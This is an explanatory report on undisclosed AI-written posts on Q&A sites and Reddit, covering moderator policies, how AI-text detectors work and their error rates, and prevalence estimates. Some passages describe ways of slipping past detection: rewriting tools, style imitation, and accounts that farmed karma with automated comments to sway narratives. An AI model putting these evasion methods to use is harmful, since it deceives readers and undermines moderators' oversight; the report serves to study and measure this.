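# Undisclosed AI-generated text on forums and Q&A sites, and its effects on shared knowledge

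## What undisclosed AI text is and how Q&A sites build shared knowledge

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Within days, users had posted thousands of its answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer (Q&A) site for programmers, and on 5 December the site's moderators banned such answers. The moderators explained that telling a bad answer from a good one often took a close reading by someone who knew the subject, and that the volume had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who do that reading. ITPro reproduced their notice in *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*.

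Undisclosed AI-generated text is text written by a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and posted with no indication of this. Moderators have reported it on forums for history, investment and fiction writing. How much harm it can do depends on how a site turns strangers' contributions into information that others can rely on, and Q&A sites have the most formal procedure for that.

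### From single answers to a shared library

A user posts a question, and anyone else may answer it, so one page can hold several answers. Readers vote each answer up or down, the site ranks the answers by votes, and the asker may mark one as accepted. Acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker, according to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, and some askers never return to switch their choice when a better answer arrives. Most sites in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs, still pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, though a Meta Stack Exchange FAQ lists Stack Overflow as an exception. Users can also edit one another's posts, so a page can improve long after the asker has left.

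Nobody pays the people who do this work. Posnett, Warburg and colleagues, in *Mining Stack Exchange*, call the network a gift economy, in which answers are free to all and writers earn reputation points. Joel Spolsky, who launched Stack Overflow with Jeff Atwood in 2008, described the original points system in *Strange and maddening rules* (Joel on Software, 2018). An upvote on an answer earned its writer ten points, while a downvote took two points from the writer and, to discourage abuse, one from the voter. An accepted answer earns its writer fifteen. Points also unlock moderation powers, so experienced users do much of the policing. Moderators, who are usually unpaid volunteers too, have further authority to remove posts and suspend accounts.

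Rewards of this sort caused problems long before chatbots. Spolsky recalls an older programming forum, Experts Exchange, that charged for reading answers but gave free membership to people who wrote enough of them. The people who most wanted free membership were not the best programmers, and the quality of the answers fell. Spolsky still considers points a weak incentive that can't make people do what they have no interest in doing. But he formed that view when a passable answer took some effort to write, and a weak incentive may be enough when an answer takes a minute.

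Most of the benefit goes to people who never post. Spolsky estimated that the site gets about 1,000 visitors for every person who asks a question, many of them from search engines, and the founders designed it more for those visitors than for the asker. Eleven years after the launch, in Joel on Software's *The next CEO of Stack Overflow*, he reported over 100 million monthly visitors to the whole network and about 125,000 people writing answers each month, or some 800 visitors per writer. The site's introductory tour, which the prolific answerer Jon Skeet quotes in *Stack Overflow Culture* (2018), calls it "a library of detailed answers to every question about programming." An error in that library can reach many readers. The asker can try the answer and complain, but someone who finds the page three years later can judge it only by the votes, the checkmark and the look of the text.

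Reddit and Hacker News, by contrast, are discussion forums. Their threads have no accepted answer and aren't expected to settle anything. Reddit is divided into user-run communities called subreddits, each with volunteer moderators and its own rules in addition to the site-wide ones. On Hacker News, a technology site, people mostly comment on articles that other users have submitted. Both sites rank posts by votes and keep a running score, called karma, for each user. *What do I need to know to get the most out of this site?*, a guide for new users of one Stack Exchange site, describes the Q&A format as a more efficient way to get answers but not a replacement for discussion.

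The difference matters because accurate AI text can still spoil a conversation. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen moderators from subreddits that restrict AI content for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where users ask for simple explanations, objected to AI answers even when they were right, because the point was for people to write in their own words. A moderator of r/changemyview, where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion, asked how anyone could change the view of a person who had only posted ChatGPT's view. The two kinds of site overlap, though. Subreddits such as r/AskHistorians work like Q&A sites without the checkmark for accepted answers, and their moderators also worry about accuracy.

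### Generated, assisted, undisclosed

AI-generated text is text that a language model wrote entirely or almost entirely, such as a chatbot's reply to somebody's question that a user pastes into the thread unchanged. AI-assisted text is partly the work of a model and partly the work of a person. For example, a programmer might find a bug, test the fix, and then have a chatbot tidy up the explanation. Either kind is undisclosed if the post includes no statement that AI wrote or helped write it. The pasted reply would count as disclosed if it began with a line naming the chatbot and the question the user gave it.

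Neither term implies an automated account. Lloyd and colleagues found that moderators used "AI-generated" for images, text and anything a bot posted. But people paste chatbot answers by hand, and spam bots were posting copied or scrambled text well before ChatGPT.

People disagree most often about translation. An r/AskHistorians moderator described an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it into English. The moderator thought this was perfectly acceptable because the intellectual contribution was the historian's own. Stack Exchange staff were stricter. Their *Proposed changes to Help Center articles* (2024) defined AI-generated content as anything made "in part or in whole" with a tool that writes a response to a prompt. They acknowledged that editing and translating are closer to transforming a text than to generating one, but warned that the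 tool may still add information that wasn't in the original. Under that definition, the historian should tell readers about using ChatGPT. Moderators of r/WritingPrompts, a forum for practising fiction, reject all AI use, and one of them dismissed the comparison between banning ChatGPT and banning spellcheckers.

Other cases depend on how much of the thinking was the person's. A LessWrong commenter reported using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to turn their thoughts into "normal speech". In a single thread, the comment written with Claude had 13 upvotes and the one written without it had 1. Two comments can't show how AI affects votes, but they do explain the temptation to use it. A Wikipedia editor interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) was praised by a colleague for copyediting that ChatGPT had done. Another editor said that nobody knows exactly what "using LLMs" (large language models)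 covers, and that people tend to assume the worst version, text pasted in without review.

These boundaries affect every count of AI text, because strict and loose definitions will give different totals for the same forum. They also decide which posts get labelled. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, runs posts through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and labels them based on the results. Disclosure there depends on the detector instead of the author's honesty, though some posts with a small amount of AI writing go unlabelled and authors can dispute a label.

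### Who posts it, and why

Many of the people who post AI text seem to want to help. The r/AskHistorians moderators described users who admire the forum, lack the knowledge to contribute to it, and turn to a chatbot hoping to offer something decent. Stack Overflow's moderators were less sympathetic to the same behaviour. VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their complaint about people trying out ChatGPT "without the expertise or willingness to verify" what it produced.

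Some statistical evidence supports the picture of the eager novice. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) studied Stack Overflow users who, in the year before ChatGPT, had posted at least ten times and mostly asked questions. After ChatGPT came out, this group's answers became more similar in meaning to those that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave to the same questions. The similarity barely changed for users who had mostly answered questions. The share of the askers' answers that were accepted fell by about two percentage points. The askers also posted more answers per person, though part of that rise came from the least active answerers in the group dropping out. Similarity to a chatbot's answers is only a proxy for chatbot use, and the data cannot distinguish novices who wanted to help from those who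 wanted points.

Some users do want points, which can bring privileges. Some subreddits use karma to decide who may post, and a language model makes karma easy to earn by commenting on everything. A participant in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on the Python language's forum, predicted that accounts would build up trust with AI answers in order to send spam later. An r/news moderator told Lloyd and colleagues about an operation that raised its accounts' karma through automated commenting and then used the accounts to try to sway a narrative.

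Marketers use AI text to disguise advertising. On r/CryptoCurrency, for example, promoters posted AI-written "research" about a coin as if an ordinary user had done it. Trolls use AI to write longer provocations that sound more reasonable. Researchers have also posted undisclosed AI text on r/changemyview, which angered members when they found out.

Nobody knows how large each group is. The interviews date from the summer of 2023, and the moderators inferred motives from the posts they had caught, which are probably the clumsier ones. The r/news moderator said "there has to be a lot that we're missing."

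### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Before chatbots, a long, orderly, and detailed answer was decent evidence that its writer knew something about the subject or had at least spent time on it, because people who know nothing about a subject seldom make the effort to write one. Readers who could not judge the content could rely on that evidence, though many confident but misinformed people also wrote such answers. A language model can produce them with almost no effort from the user. In 2022, Stack Overflow's moderators said the main problem with ChatGPT's answers was that they were often wrong but looked as if they might be good. An r/AskHistorians moderator called such text "truthy-seeming" because it came with citations, some of them to works that did not exist.

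When posters disclose that a chatbot wrote an answer, readers can run the code before trusting it, look up the references, or skip the answer if the same chatbot has already given it to them. Stack Exchange gave all these reasons for its referencing rule, and asked posters to mark which passages came from AI and to name the tool, since tools fail in different ways. An interviewee in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) similarly wanted a label on any post from a bot and a requirement to give sources.

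Undisclosed AI text also makes conversation harder. In July 2026 the Hacker News moderator dang explained that the site does not allow AI text in comments and that readers there increasingly discount articles that sound like AI. One reader replied that when a document they review at work is AI-written and has a gap, they cannot tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or failed to proofread the AI's output, so they cannot give useful feedback. Others in the thread disagreed. One argued that whoever puts their name to a text is responsible for it, whatever tool they used, and another that readers should judge the argument regardless of who wrote it. That is good advice for readers who are able to judge the argument, but people who reach a Q&A site from a search engine usually come because they can't.

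Posters have strong reasons not to disclose AI use. Sites punish AI text, readers look down on it, and *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) cites a finding that AI-written messages make people feel heard, but less so once they learn that AI wrote them. This weakens rules that rely on posters to disclose AI use voluntarily. Until early 2023, r/CryptoCurrency let people use AI for part of a post if they said so. Many did not, quality fell, and the community voted for a ban.

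An r/AskHistorians moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that people can paste in AI text very quickly, while moderators need far longer to judge it because they have to read a suspect answer to the end. If, hypothetically, an answer takes thirty minutes to write and five to check, one reviewer can keep up with six people writing without a break. If pasting from a chatbot takes one minute and checking still takes five, a single person posting continuously needs five reviewers. Chatbot answers also tend to run long, which increases the checking time. Kim and colleagues suggest using the same technology to build tools that help answerers verify code and flag unsupported claims before posting. That would move some of the checking back to the people posting, if they chose to use the tools.

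### Posted text and departed users

AI also affects these sites without anyone posting AI text. A programmer with a bug can ask a chatbot and never visit Stack Overflow. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, distinguish between two roles that chatbots play. They compete with the sites as a source of answers for people with questions, and they reduce the work of writing answers for people who post them. A ban on AI text can change only what gets posted, because people can still take their questions to a chatbot.

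The harms differ as well. Posted AI text adds to a site's shared knowledge, perhaps with errors, but when people ask a chatbot instead, nothing is added, even if the reply is perfect. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) stress in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that conversations with a chatbot do not join the shared pool. Other people cannot correct the exchange or find it by searching. Some interviewees in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* imagined an AI agent that would, with the user's consent, post a helpful chatbot reply to the relevant thread under an "AI-generated" label. Stack Exchange has tried its own version, an Answer Assistant meant to cut the number of unanswered questions, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*.

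The two effects are hard to separate. If experts leave, fewer people remain to catch bad AI answers, and as bad answers accumulate, more people have a reason to leave. Each research method captures only part of this. Detectors can estimate how much posted text AI wrote, but not how many questions go to chatbots instead. Laboratory tests score a model's answers, which may differ from the ones people choose to post. Counts of questions and answers reflect both effects at once. Comparing sites that banned AI text with sites that did not shows the effect of the ban more clearly than the effect of the text. Interviews with moderators reveal motives and workload, but only for the posts the moderators noticed.

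## Tests of detection: how well software and readers recognise AI text

A detector gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the text looks like AI writing. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it is flagged. Detectors differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### How detectors work

Some detectors, such as Pangram, are classifiers. Their developers train a neural network on many texts labelled as written by people or by language models, and it learns to predict the label without anyone specifying which features of the writing to use. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the current version misclassifies and train on them again to reduce false positives.

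Pangram labels each document human, mixed or AI, and estimates the share that AI wrote. Open Pangram, a free model from the same company, sorts English text into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. GPTZero, another commercial detector, uses the same three labels as Pangram, but sources differ on how it works. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (Alshammari and Rao, 2025) describes it as a classifier trained on human and machine text. Epoch AI says it relies on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies through the text.

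Statistical detectors judge a text only by how predictable it is, and they need no labelled examples. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the detector runs one over the text and records the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Detectors usually summarise these probabilities as perplexity, which is 4 if the model gave each word a one-in-four chance and 20 if it gave each word a one-in-twenty chance. Models tend to write words that other models rate as likely, and people do so less often, so low perplexity points to AI.

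Perplexity alone can mislead, because an AI answer to a strange question is full of unlikely words if the detector doesn't see the question. Binoculars corrects for this with a pair of related models. It divides the text's perplexity by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how unlikely one model rates the words that the other would have predicted at each point. A low ratio points to AI because the text is close to what a model would probably have written. According to *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), Fast-DetectGPT uses a small language model to compare the probability of the actual wording with the probabilities of altered versions. Wording that is much more probable than its alternatives probably came from a model.

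### What a flag is worth

At a given threshold, a detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises both. A moderator also needs to know how likely it is that a flagged post is AI text, which depends on both rates and on how much of the forum's text is AI-generated.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts and AI wrote 300 of them, or 3%. A detector that catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human posts would flag 270 AI posts and 97 human ones, so 26% of its flags would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 human posts, it would flag about one human post, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags also depends on how much of the forum AI wrote. If AI wrote 30% of the posts, the detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts would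 flag 2,700 AI posts and 70 human ones, and under 3% of its flags would be wrong.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives an estimate of prevalence. The flagged share of all posts equals prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, in which specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

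In the example, the flagged share is 367 out of 10,000, or 0.0367. The numerator is 0.0367 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.0267, and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89. Dividing them gives 0.03, the 3% at the start, without having to identify which flags were wrong.

The correction works only if the error rates are right for the texts in question, and rates from benchmarks (standard collections of labelled texts) often aren't. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human text in a benchmark. At that threshold, it flagged 4.5% of 1.3 million English web pages from before 2022, when the web held very little AI text. With a 4.5% false positive rate, the forum's 3.67% of flagged posts would give a prevalence below zero, so the flags would be no evidence that the forum had any AI text.

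Tests can also overstate a detector's sensitivity. The same team found that Open Pangram caught 90% of fully AI-generated English text on a set of benchmarks that included one its developers had used in training. Without that benchmark, it caught 73%. Using the 90% figure would have made the team's estimates of how much text was AI-generated about a fifth too low.

### Tests of the software

The lowest published error rates come from Pangram, a company that sells a detector. Its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays, compared with the 0.51% that the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin reports for its own detector. Outside researchers have also tested Pangram, though some had ties to the company.

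Error rates vary widely between AI detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from Amazon reviews to novels, and on counterparts to each passage written by four AI models. At a threshold of 0.5, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the AI ones. OriginalityAI, a third commercial detector, flagged few human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. An older open-source classifier, trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages.

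Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. That is a good result, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 495. On the example forum, a rate of 0.6% would mean 58 wrong flags and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one, and only large samples can distinguish the two rates.

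Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages drawn at random from before 2022, and it flagged two as AI-generated. Pangram donated credits to the team but did not direct the research. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human-written documents in English, and it flagged none. One member of that team works for Pangram, and the team left out documents whose human authorship they doubted, which makes the test somewhat easier. The oldest test had the highest false-positive rate. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that an early version of Pangram flagged three of 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines. Russell later helped write Pangram 4's technical report.

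| Test | Human texts | Pangram's wrong flags | GPTZero's wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 150 published articles | 3 | 1 |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0 | 14 |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0 | 0 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages | 2 | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 documents | 0 | not reported |

Together, these tests make a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 plausible for recent versions of Pangram on English prose of a few hundred words, counting only texts that Pangram calls AI outright. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False positives were rare for "AI" verdicts, but for Pangram they were much more common when "mixed" verdicts also counted as flags.

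People can also ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a text. In 2026 the literary magazine Granta drew mockery for asking Claude this about a prizewinning story, but Desai and colleagues concluded that Granta had only been a few months too early. They gave leading models a single text and a plain prompt. On 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. Models have become this accurate only recently. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged authorship with 55% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Cheaper models can still be poor judges. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is free to download, wrongly flagged about 14% of the fully human documents in that sample.

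### What makes AI text harder to catch

AI text has remained recognisable as models have improved. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from short, ordinary prompts. Pangram missed none of them, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly identified all 200 texts by recent models, including Reddit posts. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company whose model had written the text for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

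Detection rates also depend on what the user asks for. When Epoch AI told models to imitate a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the AI-generated scientific writing. A forum that uses a detector will therefore mostly catch people who paste in a chatbot's default prose, and will more often miss those who put some effort into the style.

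Results on rewritten text vary widely. Jabarian and Imas passed their AI passages through a commercial tool that rewrites text to escape detection. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), even Pangram detected fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten scientific abstracts after a further rewrite. The difference may be partly because abstracts are short and scientific, and the rewriting may also have differed.

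Alshammari and Rao's small test is the closest to a Q&A site. They collected 49 human answers to questions from Quora and elsewhere, posted between 2011 and 2021, and had the Chinese model DeepSeek answer the same questions. Three of the six detectors were nearly perfect on DeepSeek's standard answers, but the free online "AI Text Classifier" gave those answers an average AI score of 3%. When they ran answers from DeepSeek's reasoning mode through a tool that makes text sound more human, GPTZero's average AI score fell from 94% to 52%, and QuillBot's from 95% to 58%.

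### Short posts, other languages and mixed authorship

Forum posts are often short, which gives a detector less text to analyse. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. At that length, Pangram flagged 1.9% of the human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged about 3% of each. This part of the test had only 160 human passages, so a few reviews account for most of those percentages. Even so, the rates are more than a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 rate for longer prose. At 2.5%, the example forum would have 243 false flags and at most 300 correct ones.

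Researchers who study forums deal with the difficulty of detecting AI text in short posts by leaving those posts out. La Cava and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT only on Reddit comments of at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which cut their collection from 38 million comments to 9 million. They chose it over trained classifiers partly because most of those were trained on news articles and essays and do worse on conversation, and they lacked the labelled Reddit data to retrain one. Their results are weak evidence about AI text in the shorter comments, which made up about three-quarters of the collection.

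The effect of text length varies by detector. On Visokay and colleagues' pre-2022 English pages, the false positive rate of Binoculars fell steadily with length, from 6.9% on the shortest pages to 1.3% on the longest. Open Pangram's rate was highest on the longest pages, at 5.9%. Its errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates as much as to the writing.

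AI text is much harder to detect in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues used a benchmark with AI text in eight other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, German and Russian. Binoculars caught 15% of the non-English AI texts, Open Pangram 36% and Pangram 4 71%. The texts came from models of about 2023, and the benchmark did not include French, Spanish or Japanese. Binoculars would find less AI text on a Russian forum than on an English one even if both had equal amounts.

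Some studies test detectors on text that a person and a model wrote together. Visokay and colleagues used 258 English texts that recruited writers had produced with current models, with the model typically contributing about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested abstracts that people had written and AI had lightly edited, and found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%.

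Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the rule. Some would be correct under the "in part or in whole" definition that Stack Exchange staff proposed in 2024, but most would be false accusations on a forum that objects only to pasted answers. Benchmarks also differ on what counts as AI text. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and in the lightest version of one of their datasets the median edit changed 2% of the words. They did not score Pangram on these documents because it labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold.

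### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence against detectors concerns people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. Schnell (2026) reports in *Who Wrote This?* that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. All seven flagged 18 of them, and at least one flagged 89. After AI had revised the essays, the average fell to 11.6%.

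The likely cause is that the detectors rely on predictability. People with a limited vocabulary choose common words, which are easy for a language model to predict. The finding is therefore a serious warning about detectors that work this way, but it does not necessarily apply to classifiers three years newer.

Newer results do not show that detectors have stopped wrongly flagging non-native English writing. Pangram (2026) reports that version 3.3 of its detector does this less than the previous version, but that is the company's own account. Epoch AI tested writing by 99 well-known authors, and Jabarian and Imas broke down their main results by genre and model, not by the writer's first language. An overall false positive rate near zero could therefore hide a higher rate among non-native writers if they were a small part of the sample, which matters on programming sites, where many users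 write English as a second language.

Detectors also have difficulty with translated text. When Pangram launched version 3.3, it acknowledged a slight rise in false positives on human-written text that had been through Google Translate. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for version 4.1 treats AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A moderator would learn least from a flag on someone like the r/AskHistorians expert who writes in German and has ChatGPT translate the answer.

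### Human readers

Before ChatGPT, untrained readers did no better than chance at recognising AI text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. They were right 50% to 52% of the time in the three main experiments. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped.

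The readers agreed with one another more often than chance would predict because they relied on the same bad cues. They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, though texts with mistakes were more often human. They also wrongly took long words as a sign of AI and family stories as a sign of a human writer. Repetition and nonsense did indicate AI, and a simple rule based on those alone would have been right 59% of the time. When the researchers selected AI texts that had the features readers trusted, readers judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the texts people had written.

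In a study by Russell and colleagues, readers who used chatbots heavily for writing recognised text from newer models far better than those who rarely or never did. The study used 300 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet rated their own confidence at 4 out of 5. Five heavy users, who had received no training or feedback, caught 93% in the first round and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human articles. The majority vote of these five was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

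The experienced readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", for formulaic structure, and for vaguely hopeful endings. They also noticed that people keep writing "says" where a model uses different verbs.

A moderator working alone may not match this accuracy. One of the five readers caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles, and none after the researchers had the model disguise its style. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that used Claude. The group vote masked these errors, but it required five people to read each article and write a paragraph about it, at $2 per person. The articles were much longer than most comments, and the researchers make no claim about social media posts.

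Half of the articles were also AI text, a much larger share than on most forums. On the example forum, a reader who catches 93% of AI posts and wrongly flags 4% of human ones would flag 279 AI posts and 388 human ones, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. Moderators have better odds because they mostly look at posts that already seem odd or that somebody has reported, but how much better depends on how accurate those first suspicions were.

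### An estimate or an accusation

In an estimate over many posts, individual mistakes don't matter as long as their rate is known. A forum that existed before ChatGPT can measure a detector's false positive rate on its posts by running it on the old ones, as Visokay and colleagues did with old web pages. Stack Overflow has such posts going back to 2008. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of the AI text that users actually post, with their various prompts and edits. If a study keeps false positives very low and doesn't correct for sensitivity, its estimate is best read as a minimum.

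Accusing one author requires stronger evidence. A verdict of "AI" from a current version of Pangram on a long English post is strong evidence, and on the example forum fewer than one such flag in a hundred would be wrong. But among a million posts with the same 3% of AI text, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce 97 wrongly flagged human posts. The evidence is much weaker for short or translated posts, or when the verdict is "mixed". Even a correct flag does not establish what the author did. Schnell distinguishes between judging that a text resembles AI writing, establishing how it was produced, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the prize had reached no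 conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce false positives if it works differently from the first. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged the same page in only 0.3% of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, about what one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. But requiring agreement also misses more AI text. In a benchmark where each detector alone caught about 72% of the AI texts, only 58% were caught by both. Combining two detectors from the same company is less useful, since Pangram 4 and Open Pangram tend to miss the same texts.

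Several flags on one person's posts are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent. If someone's ordinary style triggers a detector once, it will probably do so again. A moderator can check for this by running the detector on what the person posted before ChatGPT came out, but newcomers have no such posts.

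## Estimates from real sites: how much of the text is AI-generated

Estimates of the share of online text written by AI range from about 1% for Reddit comments to more than half for long LinkedIn posts. Estimates for a single site also differ, because researchers count different kinds of text and use detectors that miss different amounts of AI text. Reddit has the most studies, so the effect of those choices is easiest to see there.

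### Comments and posts on Reddit

La Cava and colleagues studied 51 subreddits from January 2022 to December 2024. They chose these by hand from the 1,000 with the most subscribers, as examples of five types of community, including information seeking, social support and discussion. They ran Fast-DetectGPT on the 9.0 million comments of at least 250 tokens and flagged a comment only if its estimated probability of being AI-written was at least 99%.

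The flagged share was low almost everywhere. Its monthly peak was 6.3% in r/askscience, 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 1.3% in r/politics, all between July and September 2023. Flagged text was rare in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth throughout. About 2% of active users posted all of the flagged comments.

The highest peak, 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, is the hardest to trust. Fast-DetectGPT was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. The researchers read some of them and found repetitive text with no punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. But Fast-DetectGPT scores predictability, and jokes that teenagers paste repeatedly are also predictable, so some of these flags may be mistakes.

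Elsewhere the estimates are probably too low. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the total, and La Cava and colleagues do not claim to know the exact share. Fast-DetectGPT is also poor at recognising AI comments. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested it on human comments and on replies that four models wrote to real Reddit posts. It scored a random AI reply above a random human one 79% of the time for GPT-4o and between 55% and 66% of the time for the other three models, where chance would give 50%. The comments in this test could be as short as 200 characters. The detector should do better on the longer ones that La Cava and colleagues kept, but it probably still missed many AI comments.

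Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained their own classifier on text from twelve models and ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments from January 2022 to July 2024. It flagged about 1.3% of comments as AI-generated before ChatGPT's release, 2.9% in February 2023, and between 1.9% and 3.0% in each later month, with 2.45% in the last month.

Most of those flags may be wrong. The classifier also flagged 1.7% of Reddit comments known to be human-written. If it caught 98% of AI text, correcting the 2.45% for both error rates gives an AI share of 0.8%. The classifier flagged 1.3% of comments from the months before ChatGPT, and using that as the false positive rate gives 1.2%. The study supports an estimate of about 1% for Reddit comments up to mid-2024, though text from people's real prompts may be harder to detect than benchmark text.

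The most recent Reddit figures come from users of Pangram's Chrome extension who agreed to share its results. The extension checks posts for AI-generated text as people scroll past them. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Pangram collected 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from Reddit, LinkedIn, X, Medium and Substack. The Decoder reports that from April to June 2026, about 3% of the Reddit items between 50 and 250 words and 13% of the longer ones were fully AI-generated.

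Replies and top-level posts differed even more. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit text in the data, and 98.1% of them were human-written, while AI accounted for 11.6% of top-level posts. A top-level post was still about five times as likely to be AI text as a reply of the same length, so length does not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that people promote things or collect karma more often by starting threads than by replying, but Pangram's data do not cover motives.

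These figures measure what people with the extension read, which may differ from what people post. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says they are probably a lower bound, since people who install a detector are more likely to mute or block AI posters. (The article discloses that Pangram used to advertise on 404 Media.) Reddit's moderators also remove some AI posts before most users see them, which would make the share that people read lower than the share that people submit. But the figures could also be too high. People may install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text, and a company that sells detectors benefits from alarming numbers. False positives are a smaller worry, because the 50-word minimum excludes the very short texts on which Pangram did worst in tests.

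Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 subreddits where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby subreddits, such as r/knitting, without flagging individual texts. For each group, they calculated how much the average Fast-DetectGPT score of posts changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25, then subtracted the hobby group's change from the advice group's. If the detector always scores a certain kind of writer too high, the error is in both periods and cancels out.

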